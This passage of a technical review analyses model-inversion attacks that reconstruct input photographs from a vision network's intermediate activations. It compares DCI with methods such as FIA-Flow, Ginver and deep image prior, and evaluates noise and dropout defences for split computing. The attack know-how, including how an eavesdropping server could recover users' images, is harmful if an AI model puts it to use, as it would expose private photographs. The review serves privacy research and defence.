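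Rathjens and colleagues attribute this to how each version fills in missing information. An end-to-end network trained on squared error can limit its error by making uncertain regions grey. A block-wise module has to reconstruct the activations of the stage before it, which favours plausible objects and textures even if they differ from the original. Difficulty in training the end-to-end networks may also have contributed. For the last two stages of DETR, they used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a thousandth of the modules' rate.

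In another experiment, which resembles DCI's schedule, they connected the separately trained modules and trained them further as a chain on pixel error, while the target network also continued to train on its usual task. For DETR, this gave lower pixel error than the separate modules, but the images were greyish and less saturated. DCI's fine-tuning may tend to do the same, although its use of absolute errors and the cycle-consistency loss should reduce the effect.

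In a further test on DETR, Rathjens and colleagues trained the module that produces the final image with LPIPS, a perceptual loss, instead of squared error. Sharpness and texture changed, but the recovered scenes had the same colour shifts and altered shapes. A perceptual loss may therefore improve how an image looks without recovering much more of its content.

The Swin results also show that making every module reproduce the true activations can worsen the reconstruction. The end-to-end network reached 44.3 dB from stage 1, while the module for the earlier patch step reached only 38.3 dB by itself. Stage 1 can't contain more information about the image than the step before it, so the module must have been the limiting factor. The modules in an end-to-end network can pass along any useful representation instead of the true activations. DCI's joint fine-tuning also allows some of this freedom.

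### The cost of inverting many depths

Separate modules have a practical advantage for a researcher who wants to study many depths. Suppose that the target network has $p$ weights divided equally among $n$ stages, and that each inverse is as large as the part it inverts. Separate end-to-end decoders for all depths would need

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} i \cdot \frac{p}{n} = \frac{(n+1)\,p}{2}$$

weights, while a set of shared modules needs only $p$. With 21 depths, that is an elevenfold saving. In practice, Rathjens and colleagues needed 96 million weights instead of 358 million for DETR, and 51 minutes per pass through the data instead of 114. For ViT, where they studied only two stages, the number of weights was almost the same.

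DCI would lose much of this saving if it kept a separate fine-tuned chain for every depth. The saving does not help an attacker who intercepts activations at a single layer, because that attacker needs only one decoder.

Rathjens and colleagues trained their modules on the COCO photographs for DETR and on ImageNet's training set for the other models, so their method is not zero-shot. They usually trained for 100 passes, although most of the improvement came in the first 20. For ViT, with batches of 64 images, 100 passes is about 2 million updates, compared with 123,000 for DCI's longest chain. Their results show that block-wise inverses can work for transformers, but not that synthetic images would be good enough to train them.

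### Inverting blocks without trained modules

Other recent methods also work through a network in parts, but none trains separate modules on synthetic images as DCI does. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) proposes solving for each block's input directly, which requires no training images. Its root-finding algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, repeatedly adjusts a candidate input until its output matches the given one. The tests used two vision transformers fine-tuned on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and aimed to generate an input with a chosen output. When many inputs give the same output, the procedure cannot identify the original.

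*A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) treats the input and every layer's activations as unknowns. It solves for one set of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed, then repeats the cycle. Unlike DCI's one-way chain, it can revise a deep layer's activations after the estimate of a shallower layer has changed. Each smaller problem is convex, so it has no local minima that are not global, although the combined problem can still have them. The method also needs a prior to choose among possible inputs. It has inverted multi-layer networks in numerical tests, but there is still no full proof that it converges for several layers.

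Two methods for interpreting networks use the original image to send activations backwards. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) multiplies the signal at each stage by the transpose of the stage's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, and then applies a small trained correction. All the corrections are trained together on the absolute pixel error of images recovered from the deepest stage, and are then reused for every other layer without retraining. The parts are therefore reusable, like DCI's, but the blocks don't have separate training targets.

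*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) calculates the corrections with a formula instead of training them by gradient descent. At each step, one linear map turns the backward signal into an estimate of the earlier activations. The method then runs this estimate forwards, compares the result with the later activations, and uses a second map to turn the difference into a correction to the estimate. The maps are calculated from calibration inputs and also work on new ones.

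Both methods need the original image because the derivatives depend on which ReLUs were active and, in transformers, on the attention weights. An eavesdropper who has only the activations from one layer can't compute these derivatives. Shu wants to show which parts of a known input a particular feature responds to, so he doesn't measure success by similarity to the original image.

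## How closely inputs are recovered

Dong and colleagues compared DCI with five other ways of inverting RepVGG-A0, their main test case. They probably took the activations from the 21st of its 22 convolution blocks, because the LPIPS of 0.443 they report for DCI also appears in their test of proxy images at that depth. None of the methods could use real training images.

Three of the other methods, rMSE, DeepDream and DeepInversion, adjust the pixels of a new image for every set of activations. rMSE, from *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), minimises the mismatch in activations plus a smoothness penalty. DeepDream began as a way to exaggerate the patterns that a network detects in a picture, and DCI uses DeepInversion to make its proxies. DeePSiM and GMI instead train a generative network to turn activations into images. DeePSiM is the adversarial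 decoder from Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up paper.

The fifth column below gives PSNR values calculated for this report from Dong and colleagues' MSE figures, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The times are for four images on an NVIDIA V100.

| Method | MSE | LPIPS | PSNR, reported (dB) | PSNR, from MSE (dB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeePSiM | 0.092 | 0.725 | 9.08 | 10.36 | 0.24 |
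| GMI | 0.104 | 0.751 | 9.40 | 9.83 | 0.072 |
| rMSE | 0.082 | 1.082 | 10.90 | 10.86 | 210 |
| DeepDream | 0.186 | 0.904 | 9.53 | 7.30 | 550 |
| DeepInversion | 0.080 | 0.602 | 10.93 | 10.97 | 1,900 |
| DCI | 0.013 | 0.443 | 18.83 | 18.86 | 0.015 |

### Reading the scores

An MSE of 0.013 corresponds to a typical error of $\sqrt{0.013} = 0.114$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 29 grey levels out of 255. That is slightly more than the noise of 25 levels that Ulyanov and colleagues added to photographs and then removed. The error can be uneven across the image. If a tenth of the values were wrong by 90 levels and the rest were exact, the MSE would be almost the same. Blur tends to produce uneven errors, small in a plain sky and large along the edge of a wing.

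At 18.83 dB, the recovered image preserves the object's colour, outline, orientation and position, so a viewer can recognise the picture, but it is far from a faithful copy. Dong and colleagues call it a "very close pixel-wise proxy" for the original, which is too generous.

The other methods do much worse. If a picture's values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey rectangle would have an MSE of 1/12, or 0.083 (10.8 dB). DeepInversion and rMSE have about the same error as that rectangle, and the other three methods have larger errors. DeepDream's error of 0.186 is even higher than the 0.167 expected between two unrelated pictures of this kind. These comparisons are rough because real photographs vary in contrast, but they suggest that only DCI recovered much of the particular photograph.

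DCI's mean squared error (MSE) is about a sixth of DeepInversion's, but its LPIPS distance is only about a quarter lower. MSE penalizes natural textures in the wrong places more than LPIPS does.

### Rows that do not agree

For rMSE, DeepInversion and DCI, the reported PSNR matches the value calculated from the MSE to within rounding or a few hundredths of a decibel. The other three rows differ by more. Averaging may explain part of this, because the average of several PSNRs is not the PSNR of the average MSE. For example, two images with MSEs of 0.01 and 0.19 have PSNRs of 20 and 7.2 dB, which average 13.6 dB, but their average MSE of 0.10 gives a PSNR of 10 dB.

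Averaging the PSNRs of individual images gives a higher number than computing PSNR from their average error, unless all the images have the same error. This could explain why DeepDream's reported PSNR is 2.2 dB above the computed one, but not why the reported values for DeePSiM and GMI are 1.3 and 0.4 dB below the computed ones. Either the two measures came from different images or a different scale, or one of the figures is wrong. These discrepancies don't change the ranking, since DCI's reported PSNR is almost 8 dB above the next method's.

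### How fair the comparison is

Retraining DeePSiM and GMI on synthetic images makes the test of zero-shot inversion fair, but it does not show how they would compare with DCI if all three had access to ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

The pixel-adjusting methods had a different handicap. In the 2021 version, Dong and colleagues describe adapting DeepDream and DeepInversion to recover a particular image. They replaced the class penalty with the distance between the new image's activations and the original's, scaled by 0.001, and ran 20,000 updates on one randomly chosen batch of four photographs. With so few photographs, a single one that scores 8 dB higher than the others raises the average by 2 dB.

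The small batch also hurts DeepInversion in particular, because the statistics of four photographs rarely match those stored from the whole training set. The penalty would therefore push even a perfect reconstruction away from the originals. Larger batches or a lower weight on the penalty might have helped, but Dong and colleagues report neither.

They blame the random starting point instead, arguing that a search from noise is unlikely to reach one specific image. That can't be the whole reason, because deep image prior, the untrained network of Ulyanov and colleagues, also starts from random numbers. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) applied it to ResNet-50 and recovered images at 25.7 dB from an early layer, though only at 13.6 dB from the last one. Deep image prior needs no training images, so it would have been a natural comparison for DCI, but the table doesn't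 include it.

DCI takes 0.015 seconds to invert four images and DeepInversion about 1,900, a ratio of more than 100,000, but DCI's time excludes making the proxies and training the inversion model. At the rates that Yin and colleagues measured on ResNet-50, making 10,000 proxies takes between 12 and 130 processor hours. In that time, DeepInversion could invert about 90 to 1,000 photographs at the speed in the table. Someone with a handful of stolen activations would therefore finish sooner by optimising each image, but a trained inverse would save a great deal of time for someone who intercepts a steady stream.

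The 2021 version of the DCI paper reports the same scores with 5,000 synthetic proxy images that the 2022 version reports with 10,000. Scores from two inversion models trained on different amounts of data would be unlikely to match to the last digit, especially since LPIPS improved from 0.481 to 0.443 between 1,000 and 10,000 images. The scores may have come from one experiment whose description changed. The later count is more likely to be right because it is consistent with the test that varied the number of proxies. The discrepancy affects the claim that DCI needs very little data more than the claim about image quality.

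### Deeper networks, in pictures

Dong and colleagues give example images for the residual networks, but no table of scores. They inverted ResNet-18 from its seventh residual block, after 15 convolutions and one max-pooling layer. They also inverted two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on labelled photographs and the other without labels, after 42 convolutions. They describe the images recovered from both networks as recognisable, and for ResNet-18 they claim "high fidelity", with visual details similar to those of the originals.

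The claim that DCI works more than 40 layers into a network rests on example pictures. These show that recovery is possible at such depths, but not whether the chosen photographs are typical or how large the pixel errors are.

The 42nd convolution is also hard to locate. DCI divides ResNet-50 into five sub-networks, and the first four contain 40 convolutions along the main path, or 43 including those on the shortcuts. Neither count puts the 42nd at a boundary between sub-networks, where the inversion modules begin and end. The activations probably come from near the end of the fourth sub-network, but anyone repeating the test would need to know the exact layer.

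### Recovering the code behind a face

SNGAN, the face generator, is easier to invert than a classifier because DCI can train on freely sampled latent codes instead of proxies. The generator also expands a short code into an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, so the inverter has many more equations than unknowns. Dong and colleagues divide the network into seven parts: the fully connected layer at the start, five residual blocks of three convolutions each, and the final convolution.

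In the examples that Dong and colleagues show, the face $\mathcal{G}(z')$ that the generator $\mathcal{G}$ makes from a recovered code $z'$ closely resembles the original face $x = \mathcal{G}(z)$. They also mix the recovered codes of two faces,

$$\alpha z'_1 + (1 - \alpha) z'_2,$$

with $\alpha$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and generate a face from each mixture. They take the results as evidence that the recovered codes fit the distribution from which the original codes came. An attacker could use this to manipulate a face after recovering its code.

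Comparing faces does not establish that $z'$ equals $z$, so it is an incomplete test of inversion in the strict sense, where the input is the code. Creswell and Bharath (2018) point out in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* that several codes may produce the same image, particularly if the generator has collapsed, meaning that it makes similar images from different codes. Someone who wants to edit a face can still use any code that reproduces it.

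Real photographs of faces are not recovered nearly as well as generated ones. In the 2021 version, Dong and colleagues suggest that this difference might help to distinguish real images from generated ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the inversion model has trained only on generated faces, so it may map a real photograph to a poor code even if a better one exists. Another is that the generator may be unable to produce that face, so no code would reproduce the photograph.

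Creswell and Bharath's method can help to separate these explanations, since it has no trained inverse that could fail. They search for the code by gradient descent, minimising

$$\ell(\mathcal{G}(z), x) - \beta \log P(z),$$

where $\ell$ is the pixel error, $P(z)$ is the probability of the code under the distribution used in training, and $\beta$ is usually 0.01. The second term discourages codes that the generator would rarely receive. If the search finds a good code for a photograph and the trained inverse does not, the inverse is at fault. If the search fails too, the generator is the more likely cause, although gradient descent can also get stuck.

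Creswell and Bharath tried this on real images held back from the generators' training. A generator of shoes reproduced a red pair without its laces, and a version trained on smaller pictures also lost some of the structure of a blue shoe. They also tested handwritten characters from alphabets that were absent from the training data. One generator could only partly reproduce these characters, although its random samples looked varied, so they concluded that it had overfitted. They criticise earlier work that trained an encoder after the generator and showed results only for generated pictures, because such results can hide this failure. The same objection applies to DCI's closest face reconstructions.

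Dong and colleagues also found that when the inversion model finds a code for a defective generated face, the generator can produce a better face from that code. This means that the inversion model did not recover the original code exactly, since the original code would have produced the same flaw.

### Adding noise before the activations leave the device

In split computing, the server receives activations instead of the photograph. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server, which runs its part of the network correctly but also tries to reconstruct the photograph. Such an attack leaves no trace on the device because it needs only the activations the server normally receives and the server's own copy of the network.

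The obvious defence is to alter the activations before sending them. Dong and colleagues tested three versions on ResNet-50: adding Gaussian noise, adding Laplacian noise (which has more very small and very large values than Gaussian noise), and setting a random share of the activations to zero, which they call feature dropout. The first 35 layers were on the device, which favours the defender because inversion generally gets harder with depth.

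Dong and colleagues tested Laplacian noise, Gaussian noise and dropout as defences, and all three made both the classification and the reconstruction worse. At the strongest level of Laplacian noise they tried, 0.2, the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, but the recovered images were still clearly recognisable. Gaussian noise went up to 0.5 and dropout removed up to 80 per cent of the activations. They plot the loss of accuracy for these two but do not give the numbers. Dropout preserved accuracy better than noise but gave less protection, and the strength of the noise mattered more than its type.

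The plots show protection as 100/PSNR, which has no natural meaning because PSNR is already a logarithm. A value of 5 means 20 dB, 7 means 14.3 dB and 8 means 12.5 dB. The plots start at 5, so recovery from layer 35 was probably no better than about 20 dB even without a defence. This rough limit is the closest thing to a score for DCI on ResNet-50.

Noise may hurt the classifier more than the inverter because a few wrong activations can make the classifier confuse similar classes. When the inversion modules combine neighbouring activations into large shapes, the errors in those activations partly cancel because they are independent of one another.

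Both sides could do better than they did in this test. A developer could lose less accuracy by training the network with noise from the start, so that the server's part of the network learns to tolerate it. An attacker who knows about the noise could add it to the proxies' activations and train the inversion modules to remove it. Dong and colleagues describe neither adjustment, so their results give little evidence of how well noise would protect inputs if both sides made these changes.

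A stronger prior also weakens defences that perturb activations. *GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an attack called GLASS, which searches a pretrained face generator for an image whose activations match the perturbed ones. According to the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the GLASS results show that perturbing activations may not prevent visually faithful recovery. A generator can fill in details that the noise has hidden, but those details are guesses.

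### Later attacks and their training images

Most later attacks on split computing that train an inverse use real images. Li and colleagues observe that the success of these attacks depends heavily on how many real images the attacker has and how closely those images resemble the private ones. Few later methods make their own images, as DCI does.

*Ginver* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to DCI. (This is not the Yin who developed DeepInversion.) Like DCI, it trains an inverse that works on new activations without further optimisation. Zhou and colleagues report that one version of *Ginver* needs neither the target network's weights nor auxiliary images. That version uses natural evolution strategies, which means it tries many small random changes to the inverse's weights and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires only the target network's outputs,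 not its derivatives.

Ginver's tests used CIFAR-10 and the faces in FaceScrub. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, about 2 per cent of the 150,528 in the ImageNet photographs that DCI recovers, so good results on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence that Ginver can recover large photographs. Random trial and error also becomes less efficient as the number of weights grows.

By contrast, Qiu and colleagues use a pretrained generator, StyleGAN2. Their attack first searches for a latent code that produces roughly the right activations. It then splits the generator into blocks and adjusts the values passed between them, from the first block to the last. Early blocks control the overall layout and later ones the details, so the search determines the shape of a face before its skin texture. The generator produces unnatural images if the values move too far, so at each stage the attack keeps them within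 a fixed distance of their starting point, measured by the sum of absolute changes.

This gives the search more freedom than one over latent codes alone, so it can move away from the faces the generator normally produces and closer to an unusual one. Qiu and colleagues report that their attack beats earlier ones, most clearly on high-resolution images and on private images that differ from the generator's training data. They write that existing attacks work only on shallow networks and images of about 64 by 64 pixels, which is not true of DCI. Their attack needs a new search for every image and a generator trained on suitable images.

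### A few real photographs and a large generator

Ren and colleagues' more recent method, FIA-Flow (November 2025), differs from DCI in what the attacker has. The attacker does not know the target network's weights or architecture but can send it images and record the resulting activations. In the main tests, the attacker records activations for 4,096 real ImageNet photographs, less than a third of one per cent of the training set. The attacker also has Stable Diffusion 2.1, a pretrained image generator.

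Stable Diffusion works with compressed images. An encoder turns a photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into a photograph. FIA-Flow first trains a network to predict the latent from the activations. This prediction, $z_s$, usually decodes to a blurred image. The second stage adapts the generator to correct it. For a photograph whose true latent is $z_x$, the training uses points on the straight line between the two,

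$$z_t = t\, z_x + (1 - t)\, z_s, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1,$$

and teaches the generator to predict the direction of travel, $z_x - z_s$. A new image then needs one step:

$$\hat{z}_x = z_s + v_\theta(z_s, 0),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction. If one number in the latent starts at 0.2 and the generator predicts a change of 0.3, the corrected value is 0.5. The training also penalises pixel errors and LPIPS distance in the decoded image.

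Ren and colleagues compared FIA-Flow with deep image prior (DIP) and other methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The accuracy columns show the share of recovered images that a ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels, and YOLO11n detects objects.

| Activations from | PSNR, DIP | PSNR, FIA-Flow | LPIPS, DIP | LPIPS, FIA-Flow | Accuracy, DIP | Accuracy, FIA-Flow |
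|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolution | 15.5 | 20.6 | 0.585 | 0.405 | 16% | 29% |
| ResNet-50, end of first stage | 25.7 | 30.0 | 0.236 | 0.100 | 61% | 71% |
| ResNet-50, end of last stage | 13.6 | 20.3 | 0.711 | 0.397 | 27% | 37% |
| Swin-B, second stage | 21.0 | 27.3 | 0.313 | 0.159 | 62% | 71% |
| YOLO11n, module 8 | 14.1 | 20.9 | 0.572 | 0.437 | 15% | 24% |
| DINOv2-B, last block | 13.5 | 20.1 | 0.833 | 0.411 | 1% | 43% |

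FIA-Flow scores 4 to 7 dB higher than deep image prior in every comparison here. Neither method has strictly more help, because FIA-Flow learns from real photographs while deep image prior uses the network's weights. The margin shows how much a few thousand photographs and a large generator can help an attacker, but not that FIA-Flow's design is better than another use of the same resources.

Some of the other baselines look weak. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method scored between 13.5 and 14.3 dB on five of the six layers, including the early ResNet-50 layer where deep image prior reached 25.7 dB. Mahendran and Vedaldi originally changed the weight of their smoothness penalty a hundredfold between early and late layers, so using a single setting for all layers might explain the uniform scores.

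Testing without the generator helps separate recovered information from invented detail. At the end of ResNet-50's last stage, the predicted latent alone gave a PSNR of 20.36 dB, an LPIPS distance of 0.643 and an accuracy of 4 per cent. With the generator's correction, PSNR was 20.31 dB, LPIPS fell to 0.397 and accuracy rose to 37 per cent. The correction made the images much easier to recognise but no closer to the originals pixel by pixel. The rise in accuracy suggests that the activations often contained enough information to identify the class, and that the generator used it to produce a recognisable object, though it may have invented the pose, texture and surroundings.

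Ren and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to describe each original and recovered image, and then to judge whether the two descriptions named the same main object. For the last stage of ResNet-50, only 18 per cent of pairs matched. Taking ten small steps instead of one raised this to 38 per cent but lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.2 dB, so images again became more recognisable as their pixel errors grew. A second score, the similarity of the two descriptions, is much less useful because it stays between 0.855 and 0.929 for every method, even where no recovered image was classified correctly.

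FIA-Flow needs few training photographs. With 128 instead of 4,096, PSNR at the same layer fell by only 1.3 dB, to 19.0, and accuracy fell from 37 to 28 per cent. The earlier trained attacks that Ren and colleagues list used between 4,096 and 1.28 million images. FIA-Flow also worked on photographs from MS COCO without further training, with an LPIPS distance of 0.115 against 0.332 for deep image prior. However, the training photographs and MS COCO both contain everyday scenes, and Stable Diffusion has learned from many similar pictures, so medical scans or satellite images would be a harder test.

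No one has run DCI and FIA-Flow on the same layer, but both have been tested at similar depths in ResNet-50. FIA-Flow reached 26.3 dB from the third stage, after 31 convolutions. DCI's plot for layer 35 suggests no more than about 20 dB, which means at least four times the squared error. The test images and exact depths differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is probably too large for four more layers to explain. This suggests that DCI fails to use much of the information in the activations. If so, a poor reconstruction from DCI is not good evidence that the activations are safe to share.

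Ren and colleagues tested two defences at the end of ResNet-50's first stage. One combines Laplacian noise with NoPeek, which trains the network to make its activations less informative about the input. With this defence, FIA-Flow's PSNR fell from 30.0 to 27.7 dB, and the accuracy of its images from 71 to 62 per cent. Deep image prior's results fell further, with PSNR dropping from 25.7 to 21.9 dB and accuracy from 61 to 27 per cent. FIA-Flow can learn from pairs of photographs and altered activations, so it may be able to adapt to the defence.

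The other defence, DISCO, suppresses part of the activations. FIA-Flow reached 26.8 dB against it and deep image prior 27.1 dB, the only comparison between the two in which deep image prior scored higher. Deep image prior also did better than it had without a defence, perhaps because the defended network has different weights that happen to make it easier to invert. FIA-Flow's images were still much easier to classify, with an accuracy of 59 per cent against 36 per cent for deep image prior's. Ren and colleagues do not report the defended networks' accuracy alongside these results, so they can't show how much accuracy a user would lose in exchange for the protection, which Dong and colleagues tried to show.

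## What recovery at each depth shows about retained information

DCI's main scores come from a single depth of RepVGG-A0, probably the 21st convolution. Dong and colleagues also recovered photographs from the other layers to see where the classifier loses information about its input. They plot PSNR and LPIPS for each layer but don't give the exact values, so only the general pattern is clear.

For a photograph like the parrot, the image recovered after layer 5 is nearly perfect, even though three of the first five convolutions have a stride of 2. Deeper in the network, the edges blur, but the scores hardly change between layers 8 and 16. After layer 21, the bird's colour, outline, orientation and position are still right. Quality then drops sharply over the last two layers. A viewer can still recognise the class after layer 22, the last convolution. The 1,000 class scores from the final layer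 reveal only the main colour.

Dong and colleagues infer that most of the layers extract features, and that details irrelevant to the class disappear only near the end. In split computing, moving the split from layer 8 to layer 16 would double the number of layers run on the phone but do little to protect the photograph, because it would barely affect what DCI recovers.

### The number of activations

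Recovery may simply get worse when a layer outputs fewer numbers. *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) arranges the network's convolutions in five stages, and the first layer of each stage halves the height and width. The table gives the sizes for RepVGG-A0 and a 224 by 224 photograph.

| Output of | Channels × height × width | Activations | Share of the photograph's 150,528 numbers | DCI's recovery |
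|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 48 × 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 400% | – |
| Layers 2–3 | 48 × 56 × 56 | 150,528 | 100% | Dips after layer 2, rises at layer 3 |
| Layers 4–7 | 96 × 28 × 28 | 75,264 | 50% | Nearly perfect after layer 5 |
| Layers 8–21 | 192 × 14 × 14 | 37,632 | 25% | Steady from 8 to 16, blurred by 21 |
| Layer 22 | 1,280 × 7 × 7 | 62,720 | 42% | Class recognisable |
| Final layer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | Main colour |

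Output size could explain the plateau, since every layer from 8 to 21 outputs the same number of activations. It doesn't explain why layer 22 gives a much worse image, because that layer outputs two thirds more activations than layer 21. Each position in layer 22 covers the area of four positions in layer 21 and has 1,280 activations, compared with 768 for those four combined. However, many of layer 22's activations may be zero after ReLU. If only 7 per cent were nonzero, as Gilbert and colleagues found in the last convolution of VGG16, about 4,400 would remain across the whole layer.

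Size probably matters more at the final layer. RepVGG averages each of the 1,280 channels over its 49 positions before it computes the class scores, and the average is the same whether a red patch was at the top left or the bottom right. Even so, the 1,000 scores could describe much more than a colour, since at 32 bits each they take up 4,000 bytes, enough for a small compressed picture.

Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered images from even less information. They replaced every nonzero activation in AlexNet's first fully connected layer with the same positive number, which left only the pattern of zeros and nonzeros and the activations' overall magnitude. The recovered images hardly changed. The layer has 4,096 activations, so the pattern takes up at most 512 bytes.

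Dosovitskiy and Brox also separated the effect of a layer's size from the effect of training. They trained autoencoders, in which AlexNet's layers and the decoder learn together to reproduce the image, and compared these with decoders for the ordinary classifier. Each layer had the same number of activations in both. AlexNet's fifth convolution layer outputs 9,216 numbers after pooling, about 6 per cent of its input, and the autoencoder recovered the image from them almost perfectly. The error was much larger for the classifier's version of that layer. They estimate from this difference how much image information is lost because AlexNet learned to classify. Layers 8 to 21 of RepVGG-A0 output a quarter as many numbers as the photograph contains, so their size alone probably doesn't cause the blur in DCI's images.

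RepVGG's identity branches may also contribute to the plateau. During training, each layer adds up a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution and, where the input and output have the same shape, an identity branch that copies the input. After training, the developers fold the branches into one convolution by adding their weights. If, for one channel, the 3 by 3 branch has a centre weight of 0.1, the 1 by 1 branch contributes 0.2 and the identity branch 0.8, the folded centre weight is 1.1, so the output contains a strong copy of the input. Layers 9 to 21 all had an identity branch, but layers 8 and 22 could not have one because they change the shape. Testing this explanation would require inverting a similar network trained without identity branches.

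### Why layer 3 cannot add information

The plot shows better recovery after layer 3 than after layer 2, which is odd because layer 3 computes its output entirely from layer 2's. By the data-processing inequality, layer 3 can't add information about the input, so it can't "enhance the information" in the ordinary sense, as Dong and colleagues suggest it may.

The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For an input $X$ and activations $U$, it is

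$$I(X;U) = H(X) - H(X \mid U),$$

where $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the input in bits, and $H(X \mid U)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $U$ is known. If a later layer computes its activations $V$ from $U$ alone, then

$$I(X;V) \leq I(X;U).$$

Suppose the input is one of four equally likely photographs, A, B, C and D, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Layer 2 produces unique activations for A and for B, but the same activations for C and D. Half of the time the activations identify the photograph, and half of the time they leave two candidates, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so layer 2 retains 1.5 bits. Layer 3 receives the same input for C and D, so it must produce the same output for both and can retain at most 1.5 bits.

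A similar argument applies directly to reconstruction errors. Let $e^*_k$ be the lowest average error that any decoder could reach from layer $k$, and let $\hat{e}_k$ be the error of the decoder that someone actually trained. Anyone with layer 2's activations can run them through the target network's own layer 3 and then use the decoder for layer 3. The result is the same image as before, so layer 2 allows a reconstruction at least as good as layer 3 does. Together with the measured dip, this gives

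$$e^*_2 \leq e^*_3 \leq \hat{e}_3 < \hat{e}_2.$$

DCI's inversion model for layer 2 therefore has an error at least $\hat{e}_2 - \hat{e}_3$ above the best possible. The dip shows a weakness in the inversion model, and the score at any layer measures only what that layer's inversion model can extract.

One possible reason is DCI's training schedule. The inversion model for layer 3 has one more module, and its earlier modules have been fine-tuned for another 3,000 updates. Layer 3 may also encode the same information in a form that a small convolutional module can use more easily.

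Dosovitskiy and Brox similarly found that their autoencoders recovered images best from the fourth convolution layer, not the first. They explain that the first layer, with a stride of 4 followed by max pooling, already loses a lot of information, and that the longer decoders for deeper layers can compensate by learning a better prior. Each autoencoder had its own trained encoder, so the inequality can't be used to compare them directly, but the explanation would also apply to DCI.

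The inequality also means that layer 8 contains at least as much information as layer 16. Layer 8 may contain much more that DCI fails to recover, so the plateau in scores between the two layers does not show that they contain equal amounts.

### Recovering more from the class scores

How much can be recovered from the final layer depends heavily on the decoder. DCI recovered only the main colour from RepVGG-A0's class scores, but Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours, rough contours and the approximate positions of large objects from AlexNet's. Mahendran and Vedaldi's earlier reconstructions from AlexNet's higher layers had lost colour and position completely. The activations still contained that information, since Dosovitskiy and Brox's method could recover it.

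Dosovitskiy and Brox tested whether the recovered colours came from the activations or from a prior, which had supplied the colour when they recovered green grass from greyscale descriptions. They used a photograph of a red apple and copies recoloured green and blue. The decoder recovered the apple's colour accurately from the class scores. Knowledge of ordinary apples would not have produced a blue one, so the colour must have come from the activations.

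The most likely classes contribute little to the recovered image. Dosovitskiy and Brox kept only the five largest class scores, setting the rest to zero, and in a separate test removed only those five. Removing the top five made little difference, so most of the visual detail was in the small scores of the other 995 classes. A low score for "lemon" may still be slightly higher for a yellow bird than for a blue one. A decoder can learn to use such differences even though they don't affect the predicted class.

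Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, recovered far more detailed pictures from class scores. They trained a generator to make a 64 by 64 image from the 1,000 scores $z$ and 120 random numbers, together with a discriminator. For an image $\bar{x}$, the discriminator computes

$$D(\bar{x}, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^\top \Psi(\bar{x}),$$

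where a deep network turns the image into a list of features $\Psi(\bar{x})$. The learned weights $w_1$ reward features that make any image look real, while $W_2 z$ rewards features that fit these particular scores. A sharp picture of the wrong bird would do well on the $w_1$ term and badly on the other, so the generator has to make images that are both natural and consistent with the scores.

The recovered images usually had the right colours, textures and backgrounds. But objects often faced the wrong way, were slightly out of place or appeared in the wrong number, such as too many hockey players. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lose orientation and position because their training includes flipped and shifted copies of each photograph.

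Teterwak and colleagues also retrained the adversarial decoder from Dosovitskiy and Brox's follow-up paper to invert the same classifier, a 152-layer ResNet. Four people each compared 64 pairs of recovered images and judged the image from Teterwak and colleagues' own decoder closer to the original 87.5 per cent of the time. The older decoder scored slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.309 against 0.314. Teterwak and colleagues think this is because it trains on a perceptual loss very similar to LPIPS, the same problem that affects DCI's cycle-consistency loss.

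The failure to recover orientation may help explain why DCI recovers only a colour from the final layer. If the class scores are consistent with a parrot facing either left or right, a decoder trained on pixel errors does best by producing a blurred blend of the two. If the scores are also consistent with many positions, the blend is little more than a patch of the bird's colour. A generator trained against a discriminator instead produces one plausible arrangement, so the parrot is recognisable even when it faces the wrong way.

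The networks and training data differ too much for a direct comparison. DCI used a few thousand synthetic images, while Teterwak and colleagues used ImageNet's training photographs. RepVGG-A0's scores may also contain less detail than ResNet-152's. Still, the results suggest that details may remain at the last layer even though DCI fails to recover them.

### Separating the activations from the prior

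A decoder may fill in details of a recovered image from its prior. Dosovitskiy and Brox gave their decoders random activations, drawn independently for each unit from the range of values it takes on real photographs. The images from the convolutional layers looked like abstract art, but those from the fully connected layers looked fairly realistic, although they corresponded to no photograph. So a realistic image is poor evidence of retained information unless it matches the original in ways that the prior could not predict.

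Mismatched activations provide a simple control. Take a photograph $x$ and a different one, $\tilde{x}$, run both through the target network, and compare both recovered images with $x$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x,\, G(F(\tilde{x})))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(x,\, G(F(x)))\big],$$

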